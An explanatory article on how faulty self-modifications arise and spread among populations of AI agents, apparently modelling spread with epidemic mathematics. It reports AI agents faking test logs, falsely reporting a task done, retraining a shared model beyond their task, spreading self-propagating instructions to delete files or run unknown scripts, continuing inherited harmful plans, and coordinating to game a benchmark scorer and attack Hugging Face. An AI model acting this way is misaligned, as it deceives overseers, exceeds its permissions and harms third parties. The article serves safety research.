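# Fault tolerance among self-modifying AI agents and the limits of verifying their changes

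## What are self-modifying agents, and what does fault tolerance ask of a population of them?

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can make lasting changes to what determines its behaviour: its instructions, memory, tools, code and, in some systems, the model's weights. Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must keep working when some of their parts are defective. It becomes relevant when many such agents run together, because one agent may change itself for the worse, and others that copy its files, descend from it or act on its messages may take on the defect.

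*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, meant to adapt from experience with little or no human input. If nobody reads every change, some other procedure, called the gate, has to determine which changes stay. A gate can let through a bad modification, which is a change that harms the agent's users, other agents or the system as a whole, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

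### What an agent can change

A language model by itself turns text into text. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the code, prompts and tools that make the model an agent. It runs commands, feeds the results back to the model and ends the job.

Instructions are the easiest thing to change. They usually sit in a text file that the model reads at the start of each job, and an edit works only to the extent that the model follows it. Similarly, the agent saves notes on past jobs in memory and retrieves them later, so a wrong note can misdirect a job long afterwards. Tools are scripts that the agent can write once and call again. Changes to harness code have wider effects because they alter steps that no instruction controls. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ten of 17 versions of a coding agent submitted an empty patch on the same task. Allowing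 more retries had not reliably helped. The harness could close a job without checking that a patch existed, and a later version added this check and a limited number of repair attempts.

An agent can also change the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a model writes its own training data and can set the options for the training run. Changes to weights are harder to review than edits to an instruction file, which a person can read, because the difference between two sets of weights is a very long list of numbers.

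Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that whether any of this counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If an outside trainer alters a model, the model has not modified itself, but a system that includes both the model and its training procedure may have. Koch also distinguishes changes to a working rule, to the mechanism that makes changes, and to the criterion that decides which changes survive. An agent that edits its instructions is changing a rule. If it can also edit the criterion, it can approve any change, which is a good reason to keep the gate that approves changes out of its reach.

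Self-modifying agents usually change themselves in a loop, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating the proposal, and implementing the accepted update. The gate a proposal must pass varies widely in strictness. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a strict one. The base model stays frozen, and the agent may change only a small add-on and a versioned harness. Each change must pass a statistical test that draws on a fixed error budget and produces a certificate for auditors. The best-known system of this type has a much looser gate.

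### One turn of the loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool might seem obviously useful to a coding agent but confuse it outside the setting the tool was tuned for. They therefore replaced proof with scores on coding benchmarks.

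The system starts from a single coding agent with a command shell and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Only the harness around the frozen language model changes. Every version that still works goes into an archive, and any archived version with a less than perfect score can become the parent of a new version.

A turn begins with the choice of a parent, by a weighted lottery. An agent that solves a share α of its benchmark tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

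w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). If the stronger agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. The formula therefore favours agents that perform well and those that have no children yet, but it never rules out the weak ones.

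Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed and the benchmark's private tests for that task, then proposes one general improvement. The parent implements the proposal in its own code as it would any other programming job, producing a child.

The child first attempts ten tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software repositories, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140. A child's scores affect its later chances in the lottery, but it can enter the archive without beating its parent, as long as it compiles and can still edit code.

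After 80 turns, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. Two of its ancestors, from turns 4 and 56, had scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, each change had to build on the latest version that still worked, and the score reached 23.0%, because one poor change hampered every later one. The evidence for this comparison is limited, since a run takes about two weeks and they repeated the full system only on their other benchmark, Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results. Still, it suggests that the archive makes the system safer as well as preserving ideas, because the system can always return to an ancestor from before a mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and found no malicious behaviour, although tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) highlights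 runs in which the system faked the logs of its own tests.

The SWE-bench agents behind that gain ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the models Pu and colleagues give as recent examples, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Yan and colleagues describe two newer methods. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Group-Evolving Agents lets a small group of parents share their records. Yan and colleagues' own method draws on the records of every version so far. Their best agent reached 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, 3.2 points above Group-Evolving Agents under matched conditions. They used different models from Zhang and colleagues, so the difference between 72.1% and the earlier 50.0% does not measure how much the newer method helps.

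The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and a fixed procedure for generating proposals. Hyperagents, another successor, developed by researchers at Meta and several universities, combine the part that does the task and the part that makes the modifications in one editable program. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, this let the approach work outside programming, where the original system scored close to zero without manual adjustment. In Koch's terms, the mechanism itself has become a target, and anyone who relied on its earlier behavior has to check it again.

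### How agents come to form a population

An archive is a population, though most of its members are not running at any given time. Its members affect each other by descent, because a child starts with whatever its parent has written into its code. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which tainted benchmark tasks led a hyperagent to add a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification, which checks a server's identity on a secure connection. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. In the design of Yan and colleagues, versions can also affect others that don't descend from them, since the records of a version that never becomes a parent can still shape the next change to another version's code.

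Deployed copies are a different kind of population. They run at the same time and need not share an ancestor, but they read the same files, call the same skills or load the same model, so a change to what they share reaches all of them at once. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes one case. A single self-hosted model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language and got none of the held-out test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future instances of itself.

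In further experiments, the changed model reproduced sensitive information from its training and stopped refusing something it had previously learned to refuse. The change affected every service that used the model. Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, and agents were less likely to change the model when there was a clear fix in the application. They also proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. The experiments therefore show that an ordinary repair job can end this way, but they do not measure how often it does in practice.

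In some populations, agents can affect each other only by sending messages. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a two-week trial in which six agents, each on its own virtual machine, communicated over the chat service Discord and could rewrite their own configuration files. Nothing passes automatically between agents in this setup, so one agent has to persuade another to change something.

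Real deployments will mix these forms, so an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents on one frozen model. Each agent revises its own instruction file after every job, and all of them can read from and add to a shared skill library, a folder of short guides and scripts. The company keeps a revision or new skill only if the agent still passes a set of coding tasks and a second model reviews the change and finds no problem. One agent then works on a project whose test server has a certificate that no outside authority vouches for, so the secure connection fails. The agent adds an instruction to turn off certificate checking whenever a secure connection fails. The job now succeeds, but from then on anyone able to intercept the agent's traffic can pose as the server it is trying to reach.

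### The vocabulary of fault tolerance

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard statement of the terms engineers use for defective parts in working systems. It lists faults, errors and failures as the threats to a system, and prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting as the means of dealing with faults. A fault is a defect in a part. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when activated, and a failure is the system's departure from its required behaviour. The line about certificates is a fault from the moment the agent writes it, but it causes a failure only when the company ships software that accepts a forged server, which may happen months later or never.

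Fault tolerance assumes that some faults will get past prevention. Containment keeps a fault in one agent from causing faults in others. For the 1,000 agents, that could mean keeping new skills out of the common library for a time. Masking uses healthy parts to hide a fault, as when three agents do the same job and the system takes the majority answer. This fails if the agents go wrong together, which may well happen when they share a model and a library. Recovery returns the system to a correct state. For a single agent, this can be a rollback to an earlier version, but restoring its instruction file does not withdraw a skill that other agents have already copied.

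How hard it is to tolerate a fault depends on how the faulty part behaves. A part with a crash fault stops responding, which its neighbours can usually detect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the newly made agents could still edit code. The rest had broken themselves in roughly this way, and ten easy tasks were enough to identify them. A part with a Byzantine fault keeps working but behaves arbitrarily, for example by telling different things to different peers. In the classical setting, agreement then requires more than two thirds of the parts to be sound. A Byzantine fault need not involve any intent to deceive. In the Discord trial, an agent that could not delete an email reset its own mail program and reported the problem solved, while the email stayed in the inbox. Any agent that relied on the report would have acted on false information.

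Of these terms, "fault" is the hardest to apply to a self-modifying agent. In an ordinary system, a part is faulty when it departs from an approved design. A self-modifying agent regularly departs from its earlier design with the gate's approval, so comparing it with its former self cannot separate a defect from an improvement. Telling them apart therefore depends on the specification, the written statement of what a change must and must not do, and on the means of checking a change against it.

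### How a bad modification passes

Verification can mean proof, testing or review. A proof shows that a change meets the specification in every case the proof's assumptions allow. Testing runs the changed agent on chosen cases and leaves the others unchecked. In a review, a person or another model reads the change and judges it. A review can reveal harms that nobody wrote down, but it depends on the reviewer's attention and knowledge.

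The certificate line could get past all three because the specification doesn't cover the harm. If the company's document requires working code but doesn't mention secure connections, the change meets it, and a flawless proof would confirm that. A reviewer who judges strictly by that document has no grounds to object.

Or the document may have a line forbidding insecure connections, while no test involves one. If every server in the test set has a valid certificate, the agent scores the same with or without that line, and more tests of the same sort would not help.

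Selection also causes problems, because an agent that tries many revisions and keeps whatever passes will tend to collect changes that pass by luck or by exploiting the test. This seems to have happened to a mild degree in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the full set was not simply harder. Most of the gain was real, but some of it probably came from choosing the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

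Finally, changes may be harmful only in combination. Suppose one agent adds a skill that skips certificate checks for servers inside the company network, reasoning that they hold only test data. Another adds a skill that downloads software packages from an internal mirror because it is faster. Each skill works as described and passes verification on its own, but an agent that uses both will install code from a server whose identity it never checks.

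## How can one agent's bad modification reach the others?

Suppose the gate has let through the instruction that turns off certificate checking, so one agent in 1,000 now has the fault. Other agents can acquire it by descending from that agent, loading a file it has written, acting on its messages, taking over its unfinished work, or training on text it has produced. These routes differ in how much the receiving agent must cooperate. A descendant starts with the fault, whereas an agent that reads a message can still refuse to act on it.

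### Inheritance by descendants

In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new version inherits all its parent's faults, except any that the latest change happens to remove. The number of descendants with a particular fault then depends on how often the system's random selection picks agents with that fault as parents. A fault that doesn't lower an agent's benchmark score doesn't reduce its chance of being picked. If the fault arrives together with a useful change, that chance goes up, and the fault spreads along with the improvement.

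The best evidence for this route is Roesner and Kohno's experiment with a hyperagent, whose later versions kept the insecure instruction even after more rounds on clean tasks, probably because those tasks give no advantage to a version that drops it. It is less clear whether such faults can be repaired. Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found limited evidence of systems repairing a safety failure and then continuing to improve.

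Through inheritance, a fault can pass only from an agent to its descendants. Branches that split off before the fault appeared do not inherit it, so anyone with a complete family tree can list the agents that might have. The 1,000 agents in the invented company do not descend from one another, so inheritance alone would not spread a fault from one agent to the other 999. If the company started new agents as copies of its best performer, however, those copies would inherit any fault that agent had.

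### Copying of shared skills and memory files

A fault can spread from one agent to another through shared files. When an agent looks up a skill in the shared library, the harness loads the text into the model's context, where it can affect the job much as the agent's own instructions do. If the agent then copies the skill's advice into its own instruction file, deleting the skill from the library no longer removes the fault.

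Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of this kind of spread in *Mind Viruses*. They use the term for ideas or goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. They planted the ideas deliberately and had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite most of the texts over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Their results therefore show what a text selected for contagion can do, but not how often a contagious text would arise by accident.

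In the first experiment, six agents shared a software project. Five were ordinary coding agents that took jobs from a common queue, worked in the same environment, messaged each other and kept notes in a memory file. The sixth had instructions to hold and spread a belief, and it could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. At the end, the harness warned the ordinary agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them a last chance to write down what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant that the file clearly advocated the belief, counted as an infection.

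Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whale conservation, spread among most of the models. A belief in AI supremacy over humans took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In some Gemini runs, agents stopped their assigned work and wrote a script that inserted the belief's text into other files in the folder, or added a line to a start-up file that the command shell reads each time it opens. These edits made the belief a lasting part of files that other agents used. More dangerous actions were rare. Agents sent commands to the network in only one of 20 trials.

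The belief spread much less when the sixth agent could message only one colleague, which then had to pass it to the rest. The second experiment therefore tested whether a text could be passed along a chain of agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with a memory file, which it had to choose to open, and a "soul" file, which the harness loaded into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, uses the same arrangement. In each round, an agent carrying the text was paired with a fresh agent, and each had ten turns. The harness then wiped the context, leaving only the files. If the fresh agent's files now contained the text and directions to spread it, that agent became a carrier in the next round.

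For this experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues used texts that asked for a specific action and texts that promoted a belief. The four actions were creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, altering a version-control tool so that it silently marked files, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an install script from an unknown source. All four spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and among Gemini 3 Flash agents. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hand-over, then stayed roughly level.

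Much depended on which file the text ended up in:

| Where the carrier held the text | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul file of the first agent, planted there | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most carriers with the text in some other file never tried to spread it, because nothing in their system prompt mentioned it when they restarted. Text therefore spreads much better from an instruction file that the agent can edit and the harness always loads than from a note the agent may not reread. Whether a rate of 55% per meeting is enough for an outbreak depends on how many other agents each carrier meets, and the reproduction number accounts for both.

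In a longer run of 20 hand-overs, all four action texts survived to the end. Papadopoulos and colleagues had deleted everything except the soul file between hand-overs so that they could track changes in the text. They call this set-up very artificial, and the result is weak evidence about whether the texts would survive in an ordinary workspace. During the run, some versions gained a line that vouched for the text in the name of a particular agent, or a list of the agents that had carried it. When they tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some spread better than the originals.

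Beliefs were harder to preserve than actions, because agents retold them in their own words. Over several hand-overs, an argument for American dominance turned into a remark that agents depend on ordinary processors and Linux. The texts that lasted usually included an instruction to copy them word for word. A shared skill library makes exact copies, so a bad skill would not be reworded as it spread.

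General ability also did not predict how susceptible a model was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action texts even when they were planted in its soul file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a job spread the texts less than idle agents did, mostly because the job distracted them.

The most effective defence was also the easiest to add. Papadopoulos and colleagues put a paragraph in the soul file saying that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. The action texts then stopped spreading. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to clean up its own soul file. When the researchers ran 15 more generations of rewriting against the warning, none of more than 150 texts got past one hand-over, although they tried this only on Claude Haiku 4.5.

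Such a warning probably would not stop the certificate skill. The warning seems to work because each text that spread had to include an open request to be passed on, and the skill contains none. Other agents would copy the skill because it makes failing jobs succeed, and a warning about self-spreading ideas gives them no reason to suspect it.

Evidence from public networks is weaker. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found about 2,000 written to start this kind of spread. In nearly every cluster, a few automated accounts produced most of the posts. Some other agents reposted the material, but in the most prominent case the reposts ended soon after the original accounts stopped posting. The search relied on keywords and a judge model, so it could have missed subtler posts.

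Installed software can change an agent's files without persuading the agent to adopt anything. One Moltbook campaign, for a mock religion called Crustafarianism, told agents to install a package that overwrote their soul and memory files with the group's own text. The campaign stayed active somewhat longer than the other clusters, but fewer than ten of the posts with the install command came from other agents, and human interest may explain part of the activity. Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe ClawWorm, an experimental attack from 2026 that spreads among OpenClaw agents through chat and malicious skills.

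They tested the same idea on a local copy of Moltbook. Posts that relied on persuasion alone never produced a second infection in a chain. When a post led agents to run an install script that overwrote the soul file, the infection passed to the next agent about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4. The attack did not work with Claude Haiku 4.5. Reviewing what a skill says is therefore not enough if the skill also runs code, and a public skill registry can distribute the same code to many agents that never exchange a message.

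### Adoption from messages and unfinished work

Agents also affect each other when one takes over a job another started. The new agent receives a history of requests, observations and planned actions, and it may treat the plan as already approved. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to harm. Its benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios from areas such as incident response, medical communication and refunds. Each scenario offers four tools: two inspect the situation, one does something prohibited, and one resolves the problem safely.

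Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, ran each scenario in three ways. In the ordinary version, the agent received a legitimate task. In another, it received a direct request to do the prohibited thing. For the hand-over, a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals began the harmful job, inspected the situation and proposed the prohibited action. The researchers froze the history before the action ran, gave it to the agent under test as its own preceding work, and added the single word "Continue". A protected log recorded whether the agent then carried out the action. The main results cover four models as served by particular providers:

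| Model | Harm on ordinary task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inheriting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen model complied with almost every direct request because it is the same model that wrote the harmful histories. For the other three, refusing a harmful request did not reliably predict refusing the same goal when it was presented as work in progress. When the goal was handed over this way instead of requested directly, DeepSeek V4 Flash's behavior changed from safe to harmful in nine scenarios and from harmful to safe in none.

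The samples are small, with one run per scenario and condition. Even zero harmful outcomes in 20 ordinary tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the benchmark cannot show that the models rarely initiate harm on their own. It does show that a low rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to what happens once an agent inherits unsafe work.

The planned action seems to matter more than the reasoning around it. Wu and colleagues gave the agents some histories that had been cut short. With GLM-5.3 Flash, six of the 22 histories that ended on a complete tool call led to harm, compared with none of the 38 that broke off during reasoning or text. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm with any shortened history, but it did not resolve the tasks safely either, and mostly stalled or ran out of time. Wu and colleagues recommend requiring fresh authorisation for any pending action when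 a job changes hands, which is sensible given these results, although they have not tested how well it works.

A bad plan also needs a path to spread between agents on separate jobs. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments of agent evaluations whose runs were supposed to be independent. In mini-SWE-agent, a small coding harness, separate containers joined the same default network, so a program in one could read text served from another. The researchers supplied the address, so they showed that the path existed, but not that an agent would find it. Harbor, another system, gave each project its own network, which blocked the same transfer. Inspect, an evaluation framework, can generate sandboxes with no network access.

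Besides networks, shared applications and files could link runs. Some browser-based tests share applications and accounts, so one run could leave text that another reads after the first has ended. In the scoring system for SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, two attempts at the same task used the same workspace and could overwrite each other's files. Separate tasks or containers therefore don't guarantee that agents are isolated, and an operator has to test whether something written in one run can appear in another.

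Wu and colleagues propose that rare mistakes could grow into collective failures along such paths, as an epidemic starts from a single case. Their experiments do not show this. They inserted the harmful history themselves, did not measure whether the receiving agent would pass it on, and observed no chain of infections.

### Training on another agent's output

A company might fine-tune its shared model on the logs of successful jobs. If those logs contain the certificate instruction, the model may learn to follow it. A filter that searches for mentions of certificates could remove the obvious examples, but some traits can pass through data that doesn't appear to mention them.

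Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the outputs that contained only numbers. The student's rate of naming owls as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%. In related experiments, students picked up harmful tendencies, including from number lists from which the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Before fine-tuning, the owl teacher and its student differed only in their instructions, so changing one agent's prompt can alter the weights of another agent trained on its outputs.

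The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation explains why a common starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small step d. The student trains to match the teacher's numerical outputs on some set of inputs, with squared error as the loss. Let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs change with the weights near the starting point. The outputs of the two models differ by roughly Jd, so the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap of that step with d is

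dᵀ(JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and moves it towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. The argument fails if the two models begin with different weights, because d no longer describes the difference between them. The argument also covers only one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so it explains why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its strength.

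Later work has found that the effect is real but easily disrupted. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a small number of places where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens, the short units of text that models produce. Excluding those places from training removed most of the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A related effect may not need training. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which conversations containing specially chosen tokens shifted the animal preferences of other agents.

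The invented company meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because all 1,000 agents share a base model. But the experiments concern broad dispositions, so they give little reason to assume that a precise instruction about certificates could spread through unrelated data in the same way. The more immediate danger is that agents simply imitate logs in which other agents skip the check. If an agent retrains the shared model, as in Irregular's experiment, the change reaches the others without any copying.

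### The Hugging Face incident

The largest observed case of agents adopting a harmful course of action from one another occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how they came to work together.

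Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them noticed that the service from which they installed software also let them leave text for one another, and on the evening of 8 July one agent started a message board there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of all those OpenAI had launched, had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than half of them, about 700, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

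A plan to get a passing score by fooling the scorer spread among the agents, along with a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked. The agents had found a way to compute the secret strings that counted as proof of success. But from reading the benchmark's paper, they thought the scorer would also inspect their transcripts and reject any string obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check. Most of the activity on the board in the days before the attack was aimed at getting around it, and the attack itself seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

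Agents also passed work to one another. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received assignments traceable to it. Agents also used each other's behaviour as a justification. According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

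That quotation describes something like the adoption Wu and colleagues measured, but we cannot tell from the incident how many of the 700 would have behaved well without the board. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found it, and they used similar models and faced similar problems, so some would probably have had the same ideas independently. The board clearly increased what they could do, since METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. METR also warns that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that a small part of the activity is missing from its data.

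Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving each other notes through the same service since May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages in it, which led to the board of 8 July.

### Lasting changes and borrowed strategies

In the Hugging Face incident, a strategy spread between agents without any agent needing to change its own code, instructions or weights. New agents adopted the strategy by reading it on the board. The hand-over experiments also left the agent's weights unchanged and measured what it did in one session. In both cases, restarting an agent with a clean context would clear the strategy, unless the agent found the board or received the same history again.

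There is less evidence about self-modifications that pass from agent to agent. The hyperagent experiment showed one being inherited, and *Mind Viruses* showed agents rewriting their soul files and then persuading others to do the same. However, no gate tested or reviewed the soul file edits, so the infection rates do not measure how far a bad modification would spread in a population where every change has to pass such a gate. The subliminal learning experiments produced lasting changes, but researchers, rather than the agents, chose the data and ran the training.

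An agent can turn a borrowed strategy into a self-modification by writing it in a file that it will load again. The Gemini agents in the coding team did roughly this when they added the belief to a shared start-up file. The invented company's agents revise their instruction files after every job, so bad advice that helps with one job can become permanent.

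## When does a bad modification spread through the population, and when does it die out?

Suppose the agent that wrote the certificate instruction also publishes it as a skill. The fault may stay with a handful of agents or reach hundreds, depending mainly on how many others each affected agent passes it to. Epidemiologists study how infections spread in the same way, and much of their arithmetic applies to agents too.

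### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the change while nearly all the others are still free of it. It is the product of three quantities:

R = (agents exposed per day) × (share that adopt) × (days until withdrawal).

When all agents are alike, the epidemic model of Wu and colleagues reduces to the same product: the number of hand-overs an affected agent makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the harmful plan.

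Suppose 10 other agents load an affected agent's skill each day, and 15% of them copy it into their own instructions. After one day, the company removes the change from each affected agent, along with anything that agent has published. R is then 10 × 0.15 × 1 = 1.5. One affected agent leads to 1.5 more on average, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58. Growth slows as more of the exposed agents have already had the change. If cleaned agents never adopt it again, the standard epidemic model predicts that a large outbreak will eventually reach about 58% of the 1,000 agents. If they can adopt it again, the outbreak settles at a level where about a third of the agents have the change at any one time.

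Removing the change after half a day gives R = 0.75. Each generation is now smaller than the last, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

Halving the number of agents exposed or the share that adopt would do the same. But the total rises steeply as R approaches 1. If the true adoption rate were 19% instead of 15%, R would be 0.95 and the average outbreak would have 20 agents, so a small error in measuring adoption can lead to a large error in estimating harm.

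### Early extinction by chance

An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain, because the first affected agent may happen to pass the change to nobody. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one agent dies out. That happens only if every outbreak started by the agents it passes the change to also dies out. If the number of those agents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events with a fixed average, then

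q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

*Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives the general rule that the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution. At R = 1.5 this is about 0.42, so a change that could reach most of the company still dies out by itself about 42% of the time. If R is 1 or less, extinction is certain in this model.

Uneven spread makes early extinction more likely. If the time until withdrawal varies between agents as radioactive decay times do, the number of further agents each one passes the change to follows what *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* describes as a geometric distribution, and the extinction probability q rises to 1/R, or 67%. If spread is still more uneven, with most affected agents passing the change to none and a few passing it to many, q can reach 77% for the same R.

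A series of small outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the population is safe. With R = 1.5, three independent outbreaks would all die out about 7% of the time in the Poisson case, but about 45% of the time in the most uneven of these cases.

### Groups that seem safe separately

Suppose the company divides its agents into two teams and measures spread inside each. An affected agent passes the change to 0.6 others in its own team, so each team, checked separately, seems safe. But it also passes the change to 0.8 agents in the other team. The next-generation matrix records how many new cases in each team come from one case in each team:

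| | From one affected agent in team A | From one affected agent in team B |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in team A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| New cases in team B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose each affected agent in team A or B passes a change to an average of 0.6 agents in its own team and 0.8 in the other. Each affected agent then leads to 1.4 others, so the change spreads. This sum equals the growth factor only because both teams pass the change on at the same rates. If each affected agent in A instead passes it to 1.6 agents in B, and each in B passes it to only 0.4 in A, the sums are 2.2 for A and 1.0 for B, but the joint growth factor is still 1.4. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) showed that the correct growth factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these rates, which is the factor by which cases multiply per generation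 once the mix between the groups has settled.

They also explain how two groups can sustain a bad modification that would die out in either one alone. In the symmetrical example, one case in team A produces a cluster averaging 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents within that team. Each of them passes the change to an average of 0.8 agents in team B, so each cluster starts an average of two more there. If the rates within teams stayed the same, the company would have to bring the rate between teams below 0.4 to stop the spread.

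### A continuing supply of new faults

Keeping R below 1 ends each outbreak, but the gate may keep letting in new bad changes. Suppose the 1,000 agents each finish 20 jobs a day, which means 20,000 revisions in all. If one revision in 2,000 is a bad one that the gate accepts, 10 new faults appear every day. When s new faults arrive per day and each affected agent keeps its fault for T days, the average number of affected agents is

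s × T/(1 − R).

If 10 agents a day develop a bad modification independently, each modification is removed after half a day, and each affected agent passes it to an average of R = 0.75 others before removal, then 10 × 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 20 agents have the fault at any time. Without spread, the number would be five. If removal takes about 15 hours instead of 12, R rises to 0.95 and the formula gives 127. The real number would be slightly lower, because some of the agents exposed would already have the fault.

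A steady count of affected agents can therefore come from one persistent outbreak or many short ones. If there are many short ones, a gate that lets through half as many bad changes halves the count. But Wu and colleagues point out that making first deviations rarer does not by itself reduce how far each one spreads.

### Hubs and shared libraries

So far, every agent has had the same number of contacts. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 agents exchange skills with 5 others a day and the remaining 100 with 55. The average is still 10, but a busy agent is more likely both to pick up a fault and to pass it on. The effective number of contacts is the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean, a correction Diekmann and colleagues derive for sexually transmitted diseases. Here it is 32.5, which raises R from 1.5 to 4.9. Removal within half a day would no longer be enough, and the company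 would have to act within about five hours.

A shared library can connect agents even more widely. If one in ten affected agents publishes the change as a skill, 100 agents load that skill before anyone deletes it, and 15% of those agents adopt the change, then R through the library alone is 0.1 × 100 × 0.15 = 1.5. Spread by this route depends on how long the skill stays available.

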